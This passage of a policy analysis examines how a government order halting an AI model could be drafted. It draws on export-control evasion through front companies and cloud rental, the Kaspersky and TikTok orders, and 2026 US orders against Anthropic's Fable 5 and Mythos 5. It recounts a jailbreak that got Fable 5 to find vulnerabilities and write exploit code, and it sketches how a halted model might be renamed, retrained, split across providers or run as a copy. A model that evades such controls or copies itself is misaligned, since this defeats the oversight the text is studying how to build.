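Bessent announced a further extension in September 2026 after meeting the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng. ChinaTechNews.com's *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026) reports that the two sides wanted time to explore a bigger deal. On November 5, four days before the suspension was due to end, the Bureau of Industry and Security filed the extension, which runs through January 10, 2027. In its notice, the bureau made no finding that the affiliates had become less of a risk, and it again put off addressing the public comments.

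China also extended its side of the truce. On November 9 it renewed its rare earth waivers for two months and, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of unreliable entity list measures on certain U.S. firms* (2026), extended the suspension of trade and investment bans on certain American companies. On November 24 it extended a partial suspension of controls on dual-use exports to the United States until January 27, 2027. BIS had announced no further change by early December, so the Affiliates Rule will return after January 10 unless BIS acts again.

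The suspension may have been a good deal, since American manufacturers need rare earths. It also exposed a weakness in clauses that extend an order to unnamed affiliates. BIS could release thousands of companies with one short notice, without public comment and without declaring any of them safe. The companies it had listed by name, including Huawei's affiliates, stayed restricted. Removing them would have required a decision on each entry and drawn far more attention.

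A halt order against a foreign AI developer could become a bargaining chip in the same way, although a concession on minerals would not make the halted model safer. Congress could write the ownership clause into a statute, which an agency cannot suspend by notice, or allow a suspension only after officials find in writing that the affiliates no longer pose the danger. Naming the most important affiliates at the start, as BIS did with Huawei's, would keep them bound even if the clause were suspended.

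A temporary suspension also gives companies time to prepare. Egan, Fisch and colleagues (2025), in *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year*, advised their clients to use the year to reduce their future exposure and find out who owned their customers. As of January 2027, listed companies have had 14 months to sell down their stakes in subsidiaries to 49 percent.

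## Restricted chips and cloud computing obtained through front companies and resellers

An ownership test such as the Affiliates Rule does not cover an intermediary that no listed company owns. Chinese companies have used such intermediaries to get restricted AI chips or computing time on them. Many of these Chinese companies are not on the Entity List either, because the chip controls mainly define their targets by location. Since October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has required a license to ship the most advanced AI chips to China, whoever the buyer is. In November 2023, it extended the requirement to companies outside China whose ultimate parent has its headquarters there. *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (BIS, 2026) restates this extension.

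A barred user can get around these controls through three channels:

- Resale of hardware: an intermediary buys the chips and ships them on.
- Rental of remote access: a data center abroad keeps the chips, and the barred user runs its work on them over the internet.
- An account opened by a front company: the data center believes that the front is the user.

### Resale of hardware

In the best-established case, Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in Texas to smuggling and unlawful export in October 2025. According to the Justice Department, they and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. They falsified shipping papers to hide what the goods were and who would receive them. Investigators traced more than $50 million in wire transfers from China that funded the scheme.

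In related charges, prosecutors alleged that other smugglers used straw purchasers, who told sellers that the chips were for customers in the United States or places such as Taiwan and Thailand. Workers at US warehouses allegedly replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a made-up company, Sandkyan.

Sellers are sometimes complicit. In a Florida case from November 2025, prosecutors alleged that the head of an electronics company knowingly supplied chips to a front called Janford Realtor, which had never handled a real estate transaction. An honest supplier might have questioned why a real estate company was ordering them. Prosecutors said 400 Nvidia A100 chips reached China before investigators stopped two further shipments.

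By November 2026, prosecutors had charged 17 defendants in six such investigations over chips worth billions of dollars, according to a joint statement by the Departments of Commerce and Justice (2026).

### Rental of remote access

A company that can rent restricted chips abroad does not need to smuggle them. In November 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that Aivres, the California server company partly owned by Inspur, had sold 32 racks of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, about 2,300 chips, to the Indonesian telecommunications company Indosat for roughly $100 million. Indosat then rented them to INF Tech, an AI company in Shanghai. Indosat knew who its customer was, and the arrangement appears to have been legal at the time.

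It was legal because export controls apply when someone exports, reexports or transfers an item. INF Tech sends data to Indonesia and gets results back, while the chips stay in Indosat's racks. BIS concluded in 2009, and reaffirmed in 2014, that providing computing capacity this way was not subject to its regulations, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A company on the Entity List could therefore generally rent chips that nobody could ship to it without a license. There were exceptions; in May 2025, for example, BIS warned that a provider might need a license if it knew that a Chinese customer would train a model for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence.

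A halt order could avoid this gap by banning services as well as goods, as an OFAC designation does.

### Accounts opened by a front company

The public record has less on cloud computing obtained this way, probably because renting it openly was legal. Reuters found a close example in August 2024, when it reported that Shenzhen University had paid an intermediary, Yunda Technology, for an Amazon cloud account with access to Nvidia A100 and H100 chips. Yunda had little to hide from BIS, but a developer under a suspension order could use the same arrangement.

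### Megaspeed

Alice Huang founded the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed in 2023. Nvidia gave it a sought-after approval within four days of its founding, and it became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia’s Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026). US investigators suspect that Megaspeed diverted chips to China. It also did business with the Chinese technology company Alibaba, so the case may involve both resale and rental.

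Reuters reviewed Megaspeed's internal records and found $13.3 billion in contracts for Nvidia hardware that the United States restricts for China, according to AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026). The total also includes deposits, loans and linked transactions from 2024 and 2025, according to The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026), so it is not the value of chips delivered.

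The records point to this chain:

- Suppliers of Nvidia hardware, including one linked to Inspur from which Megaspeed ordered $804 million worth of systems
  - Megaspeed, which had seven subsidiaries in five overseas markets
    - Apex Enterprise Solutions, Alibaba's Singapore unit, which made agreements for Blackwell systems and for computing capacity through 2028
      - Alibaba

*Megaspeed records hit $13.3bn as Nvidia says its ‘policy is to comply’* (Stanciuc, 2026) puts the Alibaba unit's deposits at $3.6 billion. *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via Singapore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny* (Cheong and Liang, 2026) cites Megaspeed's 2024 accounts for the number of subsidiaries.

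Whether the Alibaba deals were legal depends partly on who acquired the chips. If Apex did, the seller needed a license, because Apex's ultimate parent is headquartered in China. If Megaspeed kept the chips and rented out time on them, the 2009 position suggests that Megaspeed needed no license. Large deposits make the two cases harder to distinguish, since a customer who finances the hardware and reserves it for years is in much the same position as a buyer. The law is also in dispute. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that BIS made "significant but contestable assertions" that November about the legality of earlier rentals to Chinese companies.

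Diverting the chips themselves would be a clearer violation. Bloomberg reported that two Chinese firms had installed Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data center linked to Huang. Her link to the data center does not prove that the chips came through Megaspeed.

The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 after its own monitoring turned up suspicious activity. It asked Nvidia for records in May 2025. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents and Singaporean officers inspected Megaspeed in person and interviewed Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took over the case as a criminal investigation. EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026) found no reported charges against Nvidia or Megaspeed as of November 11, 2026. Constantin's *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left in August 2025* (2026) reports that Megaspeed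 denies breaking export rules and says Huang has had no role since August 2025. Nvidia says its policy is to comply with export rules.

Megaspeed was still not on the Entity List two years into the investigation, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Has Not Added Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist* (2026). Officials may have had reasons to wait, such as protecting the criminal case. Nvidia's own list took effect much sooner, but it bound only Nvidia.

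### Proposals to close the rental gap

In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed that US cloud providers verify the identity of their foreign customers and of those customers' owners. Providers would also have had to ensure that their foreign resellers did the same, and to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could be used for malicious cyber activity. The customer checks were based on President Trump's 2021 order on cloud accounts. The reseller and reporting requirements were based on a 2023 order by President Biden, which Trump revoked in January 2025. The Biden administration did not finalize the proposal before leaving office.

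The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026 and sent it to the Senate. The bill would let BIS control foreign persons' access to an item over a network, much as it controls shipments. It would not ban any rental by itself, since BIS would still have to write the rules. In June, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar still called the rental gap a major loophole when they introduced the Cloud Security Act. That bill would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026).

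The Bureau of Industry and Security used chip export licenses to regulate the rental of computing power. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect in January and covers certain exports to China, requires the buyer to screen its own customers to prevent unauthorized remote access. The license applicant must also list any remote users who are in China or seven other places, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in one of those places.

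#### The November 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) went much further on November 19, 2026, with an interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*. A seller now needs a license to ship advanced chips if it knows that a data center will use them to provide a significant amount of computing power to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Chip sellers and data centers must investigate who owns or controls their customers. The rule exempts recommender systems for online shops and social media.

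The rule also applies to chips a data center already has. BIS regulations treat a change in an item's use abroad as a transfer, even if the item never moves. A data center in Malaysia that takes on a large Chinese customer therefore needs a license, even if it had no part in the original export. Data centers that were already serving such customers have until February 17, 2027, to get a license or "face future export restrictions". An operator abroad could then lose its next shipment of chips.

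"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's total processing performance is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which is roughly 15,800 units, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. INF Tech's 2,300 Blackwell chips would have about seven times the threshold performance.

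At a realistic 400 trillion useful operations per second each, 760 H100s would take slightly more than a year to perform 10<sup>25</sup> operations, the amount of training above which EU law presumes that a model poses systemic risk. A customer could train faster by renting from several operators and staying just under the threshold with each. The rule counts data centers together if they work as one over a network, but separate operators may not know about each other. Running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training one, so a barred user could keep a model in service while staying well below the threshold.

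Data centers in the United States appear to fall outside the new duty because renting out chips there does not export or transfer them abroad. The Remote Access Security Act could still affect these data centers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) may also revise the rule after public comments close in January 2027. Unusually, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

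The November rule would not help enforce a halt order against an American or British developer, because it depends on where the customer's ultimate parent has its headquarters. It also gives Chinese customers a new reason to hide behind front companies. BIS counts awareness that something is highly probable as knowledge of it, so an operator can't safely ignore warning signs, but a careful front company may not show any.

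### What a cloud operator can see

| Subject | What the operator can see | What it may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Account holder | The name and documents that the customer provides | Hidden owners, and people who direct the customer without owning it |
| Payer | The bank account or card that pays the bill | Whoever gave the payer the money |
| Amount of computing | Chip type, chip-hours, network use and power draw | Machines the customer owns or rents elsewhere |
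| Type of work | Signs that the customer is training an AI model | Which model it is, and work that the customer disguises |
| A reseller's customers | The reseller's total use | Who is using each machine |

Operators already collect most of the data on computing use for billing and fraud detection, as Ansari (2026) notes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. Software can also recognize AI training from power use, network traffic and chip activity. In one set of tests, it did so with 95 percent accuracy across ten kinds of model, but researchers have not systematically tested it against customers who disguise their work. Even perfect accuracy would be of limited use for a halt order, because most people who rent AI chips are training or running AI models, and the operator needs to know which of them is working for the halted developer.

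### Which duty suits a halt order

Proposals for controlling computing power often combine prevention with later enforcement. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), for example, proposes that providers check customers' identities before a sale and that regulators fine data centers after a violation. A halt order arrives between those two points, when the developer probably already has open accounts. The most useful duty to place on providers is therefore to search their existing accounts when they receive the order.

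Suppose a regulator halts the fictional company Tarn Models. The regulator could send every large cloud operator the company's names, registration number, payment accounts and senior staff, along with a list of accounts that Tarn Models itself must supply. Each operator would search its records within a day, suspend the machines used by any clear match, preserve the files and tell the regulator about doubtful matches. This approach would require little work from operators between orders and leave most other customers unaffected. The searches would miss a front company with new staff and a new bank account.

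Ownership checks at sign-up would make the search more effective, because an operator can't search for owners it never recorded. Checking every customer would be expensive and intrusive, so a regulator might require checks only for customers who rent hundreds of chips. Those checks would make it harder to restart a large training run, but someone could still run a copy of the halted model on a few rented servers without identifying the customer's owner.

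A customer that one operator turns away can also split its work among several others, none of which will see the total. Ansari describes a proposal by Janet Egan and Lennart Heim for operators to track each customer's chip-hours and set warnings for when a customer approaches a threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code. For a few months after a halt order, operators could report large new accounts to the regulator, which could add up the use and look for shared owners or payers. Reporting would have to be mandatory, because under a voluntary system like the one in the Cloud Security Act, an operator that valued a suspicious customer's business could stay silent.

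Resellers need to do their own search because the operator usually does not know who their customers are. The operator could forward the order and give each reseller a day to account for the machines it rents. After that, the operator could suspend any machines the reseller had not accounted for and leave the rest running.

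## Kaspersky and TikTok: orders that name a product and bind those who distribute it

In 2024, the United States adopted measures that put duties on the distributors of two named products, the Russian company Kaspersky's antivirus software and the video app TikTok. The Commerce Department wrote the Kaspersky measure so that the software could not return under another brand or owner. Under the TikTok law, which Congress wrote, the app could stay if its Chinese parent, ByteDance, gave up control of it.

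### The Kaspersky determination

Antivirus software can read almost everything on a computer, and its maker updates it constantly. The Commerce Department concluded that the Russian government could exploit Kaspersky's software to spy on Americans or install malicious code. Kaspersky develops much of its software in Russia and did not dispute that Russian law obliges it to help the security services on request. The department had to find that the risk was unacceptable, but it did not have to find that an attack had occurred. The Department of Homeland Security had already banned Kaspersky products from federal networks in 2017, according to Sidley's *U.S. Commerce Department Issues First-of-Its-Kind Determination Banning Certain Software Products and Services*. The 2024 order extended the ban to private customers.

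The Kaspersky order rests on IEEPA and a 2019 executive order, which lets the Commerce Department prohibit transactions in information and communications technology from companies subject to a foreign adversary. Morrison Foerster's *Commerce Issues First-Ever ICTS “Final Determination” Banning Kaspersky Cybersecurity Products* notes that it was the first final determination under that power. The process took almost three years. The Justice Department requested a review in August 2021, Commerce sent Kaspersky a proposed ban in October 2023, and Gina Raimondo signed the final version in June 2024. A regulator who thought an AI system was already dangerous would need an interim order during such a review.

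The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Final Determination* (2024) defines "Kaspersky" as Kaspersky Lab, Inc., a Massachusetts corporation, "together with all affiliates, subsidiaries, and parent companies", and sets no ownership percentage. The Massachusetts company belonged to a British company with headquarters in Moscow. The British company also had a Swiss subsidiary, which sold licenses to Americans through Kaspersky's website. A Russian company held the rights to the software. An order against the Massachusetts company alone would have left the Swiss one free to keep selling online.

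The order also binds Kaspersky's successors and assignees. An assignee takes over another party's contracts or rights, so a company that bought only Kaspersky's American contracts would still be bound.

#### Which software it covers

The Kaspersky order covers any cybersecurity product or service, and any antivirus software, that Kaspersky designed, developed, manufactured or supplied "in whole or in part". An appendix lists products by name, but the definition also covers unlisted products. The software would therefore still be covered if Kaspersky renamed it or had another company write part of the next version.

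The order separately covers Kaspersky software inside other companies' products, including white-labeled products, which one company makes and another sells under its own brand. The department thought these were especially risky because customers would be less likely to know who wrote the code.

The ban took effect in two stages:

| Effective date | Who is bound | What they must stop |
|---|---|---|
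| July 20, 2024 | Kaspersky, its successors and assignees | Making new agreements with US persons for the covered products |
| September 29, 2024 | Kaspersky, its successors and assignees | All covered business with US persons, including software updates and the network that collects data on suspicious files from users' computers |
| September 29, 2024 | Everyone in the United States, and US persons elsewhere | Reselling the software, building it into other products, or licensing it for either purpose |

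Existing customers had about a hundred days from the announcement to find a replacement. The order does not forbid them to keep using installed copies, but antivirus software without updates soon stops recognizing new threats. But a copy of an AI model will run as well next year as it does today, even without updates, so a halt order has to prohibit use as well as updates.

The resale ban also binds independent distributors. A shop selling boxed copies of Kaspersky antivirus had to stop on September 29. A firm that built Kaspersky's scanning engine into its own product had to remove it. It makes more sense to put this duty on the firm than on its customers, because the firm has a license from Kaspersky and knows what it is selling.

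The order exempts training, consulting and threat reports that are purely informational or educational. Anyone who violates it may owe a civil penalty, and willful violators can face criminal charges.

Kaspersky proposed technical safeguards and changes to its American staffing and operations. The department rejected them because employees in Russia would still have written the code and had access to the systems. Kaspersky's leaders could also have changed the company's internal data policies at any time.

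### What the Entity List and OFAC added

BIS added three Kaspersky companies, two in Russia and one in Britain, to the Entity List in the same week. Justia's *Bureau of Industry and Security June 24, 2024* (2024) lists both that rule and the determination. The determination stops Kaspersky's software from entering the American market, while the listing restricts what American suppliers can send to Kaspersky. The Massachusetts subsidiary appears only in the determination because it is a US company.

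Better Regulation's *BIS Issues First ICTS Ban, Prohibiting Sales and Updates to Kaspersky Products* (2024) reports that OFAC designated 12 of Kaspersky's executives and senior leaders on June 21. OFAC did not designate the company or Eugene Kaspersky, its founder and chief executive, so the freeze applied only to the 12 executives. Because he owned most of the company, they could not together own half of it, and the 50 percent rule did not block the company.

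This omission made the staged dates possible. If OFAC had blocked the company, Americans would have needed an OFAC license to keep paying for or receiving updates that summer. A halt order could similarly combine personal sanctions against executives who defy it with a separate timetable for customers.

### The move to UltraAV

In September 2024, Kaspersky moved its American consumer customers to UltraAV, an antivirus product of the American company Pango. TechCrunch reported that some of them found that UltraAV had replaced Kaspersky's software without their agreement.

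Pango took over customers from Kaspersky, so it might count as an assignee. The order would still have let it sell UltraAV, as long as Kaspersky had no part in developing or supplying it. The assignee clause stops a new company from selling the old product but lets the old customers move to a competitor.

A halted AI developer could redirect its customers' requests to another company's model. This would be useful if the replacement were a different model, but customers might not notice if it were the halted one under a new name. A regulator could require the developer to get approval before redirecting anyone, and require the new provider to show where its model came from.

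### The TikTok statute

President Trump first tried to ban TikTok in August 2020, using IEEPA. Federal courts blocked the prohibitions before they took effect, finding that they exceeded his powers under the act. Congress then passed the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act for this purpose, and President Biden signed it on April 24, 2024.

The statute, printed in the U.S. Code's *Title 15*, covers any website or app operated, directly or through a related company, by one of the following:

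- ByteDance
- TikTok
- a subsidiary of either, or a successor to either, that a foreign adversary controls
- a company that any of these owns or controls

A company counts as controlled by a foreign adversary if it is based or organized in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, if people or companies from those countries together own at least 20 percent of it, directly or indirectly, or if it is subject to their direction or control, regardless of how much of it they own. Unlike OFAC's 50 percent rule, the last test covers an owner who reduces their stake but keeps control.

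The President can also add other social media companies that a foreign adversary controls, if their apps have more than a million monthly users. He must first publish a notice and send Congress a report describing the danger. If a court struck down the part of the statute that names ByteDance and TikTok, the President could still designate them this way. A halt law that named a developer could include a similar backup.

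#### Duties on app stores and hosts

The statute prohibits app stores from distributing or updating TikTok for users in the United States, and internet hosting companies from supporting it, but it does not order TikTok to shut down. An app store or host that disobeys can owe up to $5,000 for each user who accesses, maintains or updates the app as a result, while users face no penalty. For a company that served all 170 million American users, the maximum would be $850 billion.

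These duties could stop the service even if ByteDance refused to cooperate. An app store does not need to trace ownership, because Congress has already named the app's owner. But the statute covers only distribution and hosting inside the United States, so a host in Canada could keep serving Americans who already had the app. This gap would matter more for an AI model that people use through a website, without an app store, and a drafter might also have to require internet providers to block access.

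"Host" turned out to cover many kinds of companies. Savage, a New York Times reporter, lists companies that received Justice Department letters about the law. Besides the app stores, they included the cloud providers Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, the data center operator Digital Realty, the delivery networks Akamai and Fastly, the television maker LG and the phone company T-Mobile. A regulator halting an AI service would need a similar list on the first day.

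#### Qualified divestiture

The ban does not apply after a "qualified divestiture", a sale or similar transaction that the President finds will end foreign adversary control of the app. The President must also find that the deal rules out any operational relationship between the app's American business and its former affiliates under foreign adversary control. This includes cooperation on the recommendation algorithm, which chooses the videos each user sees, and agreements to share data.

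ByteDance had 270 days to arrange this, until January 19, 2025. The President could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if the parties had signed binding agreements and made significant progress.

### The Supreme Court ruling

TikTok, ByteDance and a group of users argued that the law violated the First Amendment. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the challenge in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* on January 17, 2025.

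The court assumed, without deciding, that the First Amendment applied. It found that the government wanted to keep China from collecting data on 170 million Americans, a reason unrelated to what people posted. The court therefore applied intermediate scrutiny, which requires that a law serve an important government interest and not burden substantially more speech than necessary. The law met this standard partly because it was a "conditional ban", which ByteDance could end by selling TikTok.

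The Supreme Court allowed the statute to name TikTok because of the company's size, the data it collected and its exposure to Chinese control. But the Court stressed that its ruling was narrow and that a law against any other speaker would need a separate inquiry. Justice Gorsuch agreed with the result but had serious doubts that the law was content-neutral. Justice Sotomayor thought the First Amendment clearly applied.

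The TikTok ruling would give less support to a halt order against an American AI developer, because there might be no foreign adversary and the order would not be conditional if it gave the developer no way to resume. The reason for the halt would also matter. Officials could argue that the order had nothing to do with speech if they stopped a model because it could copy itself onto other computers, but if they stopped it because it explained how to make a weapon, the developer could reply that they were regulating what the model wrote.

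### A year without enforcement

TikTok went offline in the United States that weekend, then returned with a message for its users (Wiggin and Dana, *Supreme Court Update*, 2025). On January 20, the newly inaugurated President Trump ordered the Attorney General not to enforce the law (White House, *Application of Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act to TikTok*). The first pause was for 75 days (The Race to the Bottom, *TikTok’s Journey to the West*). He renewed it several times, although the statute allows only one extension.

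The threat of fines still had some effect. Apple and Google kept TikTok out of their American app stores until February 13, more than three weeks after the president's order, and restored it after the Justice Department gave them written assurances. Some of TikTok's hosts were willing to resume service sooner, so distributors facing the same penalty judged the risk differently. Companies could comply just as unevenly with a halt order if officials seemed unsure about enforcing it.

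The TikTok law, unlike the Affiliates Rule, is a statute, but the president was still able to make it ineffective for a year without changing its text, because only the Attorney General can enforce it against app stores and hosts. Congress could guard a halt law against this by letting state attorneys general sue as well, though a company might then receive conflicting demands.

### The joint venture and its 19.9 percent

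On September 25, 2025, President Trump declared in *Saving TikTok While Protecting National Security* (White House, 2025) that a proposed joint venture would be a qualified divestiture. He paused enforcement for another 120 days while the parties completed the deal. It closed on January 22, 2026, a day before the pause ended (Axios, *TikTok divestiture deal closes*, 2026).

The new company is called TikTok USDS Joint Venture. Fortune (2025) reported how its shares were split before the deal closed. Oracle, the private equity firm Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi investment firm MGX each have 15 percent. Affiliates of existing ByteDance investors have 30.1 percent, and ByteDance has 19.9 percent. That leaves 5 percent for others.

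ByteDance's stake is 0.1 percentage points below the statutory threshold of 20 percent. The statute adds stakes together, so a Chinese company with another 0.1 percent would bring the total to the threshold. Under OFAC's rule, ByteDance could have kept a stake of almost 50 percent.

The second finding is harder to check from outside. The joint venture controls American users' data, is retraining the recommendation algorithm on that data, and decides which content to remove. But LexisNexis reports that TikTok's global companies still manage e-commerce, advertising and the links between the American app and the rest of the world. TikTok's chief executive also sits on the joint venture's board. The statute prohibits "any operational relationship" with former affiliates that a foreign adversary controls. Selling advertising together looks like such a relationship, unless the phrase covers only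 relationships that could give China data or influence over the feed.

No court has settled this question. The statute gives challengers 90 days from a presidential determination to sue. If that period began with the September order, it ended on December 24, 2025, four weeks before the deal closed. Thompson Hine noted at the time that the agreement was not public when the president approved it. If a halted AI developer can resume work after a sale, the regulator should first publish the terms and start the period for challenging the sale when it closes.

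### The same app on government phones

An older law names TikTok without defining it. In December 2022, Congress banned "the social networking service TikTok" from federal devices, along with any successor app developed or provided by ByteDance or a company that ByteDance owns. The law has no exception for a qualified divestiture, and American users still had the same app after the sale, so the ban seemed to apply to it.

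The Justice Department's office for advising the executive branch on legal questions disagreed. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Application of the No TikTok on Government Devices Act* (2026), an opinion from July, makes three main arguments:

- "TikTok" means the ByteDance version. Congress would not have meant to ban an unrelated copycat app just because it had the same name.
- ByteDance did not develop the current app, because the joint venture is revising its most important component, the algorithm.
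- "Owned" means controlled. Few people would call someone the owner of Meta for holding some of its shares, and ByteDance cannot outvote the other investors.

In August, the head of the White House budget office told agencies that employees could use TikTok on government devices (Vought, 2026, *Rescission of M-23-13*). His office had issued the guidance for the ban.

Techdirt's *Government Lawyers Say Trump Admin Can Use TikTok Again* (2026) argues that the opinion contradicts the plain words of the law. Congress banned TikTok by name, ByteDance still owns part of it, and users never had to download a new app. The copycat example is a weak comparison, since a stranger's imitation does not inherit the original's code, users and name. The ownership argument is stronger, because the 2024 law treated a stake below 20 percent as too small to matter on its own. But the office conceded that comparing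 the two laws could support either reading, and it relied on a letter from the joint venture's own lawyer for its facts about the venture's independence.

The argument about development would be the most dangerous one in an AI halt order. If Tarn Models sold its halted model to another company, which then trained it further for a week, the new company could claim by the same reasoning to have developed it. The Kaspersky order rules out this claim by covering software that Kaspersky developed in whole or in part.

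### Whether the product could continue

| Change | Kaspersky's antivirus | TikTok |
|---|---|---|
| A new name, with the same owner | Banned | Banned |
| An independent American distributor | Banned | Banned while ByteDance operates the app |
| A sale to an unconnected American company | Still banned | Allowed if the president makes both findings |
| A sale in which the old owner keeps 19.9 percent | Still banned | Allowed on the same conditions |
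| Moving customers to a different product | Allowed | Allowed |

The results differ because officials saw different dangers. The Kaspersky order has no exemption for a sale. The Commerce Department was worried about code written in Russia and future updates from there. A new American owner would have inherited the first problem, and probably the second unless it could maintain the software alone.

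Congress was worried about who controlled TikTok. It wanted the app to be able to continue under another owner, and wrote the conditions for this into the statute. It is less clear whether Congress would have accepted this deal, given the statute's ban on operational relationships.

An AI regulator would have to make the same choice. If a model is dangerous because its developer answers to a hostile government or can't protect the model's files from theft, a sale to a more trustworthy owner might solve the problem. If the model itself is dangerous, the Kaspersky order is the better pattern.

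Defining a product by its origin can also go too far. In October 2026, SecurityWeek's *China Defends DeepSeek After US Ban of Its AI From Government Systems* reported that the Department of Homeland Security had told federal civilian agencies to remove the products of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, as well as third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek. Read broadly, this instruction could cover an accounting program because one of its programmers had asked DeepSeek's chatbot to fix a bug, even though the program contains no part of the model and can't run it. A halt order could avoid this by covering copies of the model, versions trained further, and services that send requests to either, while excluding ordinary software that the model helped to write. Models trained on the halted model's answers would need a separate rule, since they can acquire some of its abilities without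 containing any of its files.

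## The 2026 US orders against Anthropic

Two US departments issued orders against the AI developer Anthropic in 2026. In March, the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, declared the company a supply-chain risk and restricted contractors' use of its Claude models. In June, the Commerce Department required a license before Anthropic could provide two new models to foreigners. Anthropic responded by switching both models off for everyone, so the order had the effect of a halt order.

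### The June 12 letter

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the two share one underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse and was available to the public. Mythos has fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. Amazon researchers then found a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards, and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability.

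*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports two accounts of what followed. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused. Anthropic said the jailbreak had turned up only minor vulnerabilities that other public models could find too.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received an is-informed letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. BIS uses these letters to impose a license requirement on a single company. They take effect immediately, without the public notice and comment that a new regulation usually requires. BIS had used them before to block sales of advanced chips to China.

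News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes the letter as requiring Anthropic, until further notice, to get a license before any export, reexport or transfer of the two models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties but gave no reason for the restrictions. According to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*, the restrictions were to last until BIS changed or withdrew them in another letter.

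The sentence sets one limit by place and another by person or organization. The first could cover an American using Fable on a business trip to London, if using a model counts as exporting it. The second applies to any "foreign person". Harvard Law Review notes that this term includes anyone who is neither a citizen nor a lawful resident of the United States, as well as organizations incorporated elsewhere. The limit therefore covered Anthropic's own foreign staff. The letter did not require Anthropic to stop training models or serving Americans at home.

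Lutnick had good reason to name both products, because if he had named only Fable, the same underlying model would have remained available abroad as Mythos. But the sentence does not mention later versions, so Anthropic could have argued that a slightly retrained model with a new name was not covered. The Kaspersky order had avoided this problem by covering anything that Kaspersky developed in whole or in part.

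### How a partial ban became a total one

Anthropic disabled both models for all customers that evening, but its older models stayed online. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes Fable as a product deployed to hundreds of millions of people. The company later explained that the order had taken effect immediately and that it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

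More time would have helped only somewhat. An internet address suggests where a user is, but not their citizenship. A passport is not enough to identify a foreign person either, because under the regulations a French citizen with a US green card is not one, while a French student on a visa is. A business customer may also have employees of a dozen nationalities sharing one account, or may have built Fable into a product for its own customers.

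In *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, Reddie (2026) observes that shutting the models down may also have served a political purpose. A company that wants an order lifted gains allies when every customer loses service. Still, Anthropic's explanation is credible, since few online services record their users' immigration status.

Anthropic could comply exactly with the ban on foreign staff because it knows who its employees are. But Rozenshtein warned that such a restriction might exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government. A halt order should let a developer's security staff of any nationality keep working on the model, under supervision if necessary.

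Amazon's cloud division, AWS, also sold access to the two models. IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026) reproduces a notice in which AWS told customers that Anthropic had asked it to cut off everyone in every region. Reuters' *Anthropic Has Asked Us To Revoke Access To Claude Fable 5* reported this the same day. The order therefore reached AWS through Anthropic, without officials having to send AWS a separate letter.

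This worked because both companies cooperated. The main sentence of the June letter addresses Anthropic as "you" and places no duty on its distributors. If Anthropic had refused to pass on the instruction, or a reseller had ignored it, officials would have needed to send more letters. A halt order could require the developer to notify every reseller within hours, and require each reseller to stop once it receives the notice. The order should go to the developer first because the developer knows who sells its product.

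A drafter can keep a partial ban from accidentally becoming total by defining the banned class with facts the company already has, such as the name of the organization that holds an account, the account's billing country, or the location of the data center. Such a test would miss some foreigners and block some Americans, but the company could apply it the same evening. If the ban must depend on nationality, the order needs to allow time for checks and let users back in as they pass.

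An official who wants to stop everyone from using a model should write an order that covers everyone. If an order restricts only foreigners but Americans lose the model too, the government has to justify only the restriction on foreigners. In Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), two Democratic and two Republican members of the House of Representatives raised this effect on use inside the United States. They also asked Lutnick who could restore access and by what criteria. The order should have included this information so that Anthropic had it on the first day.

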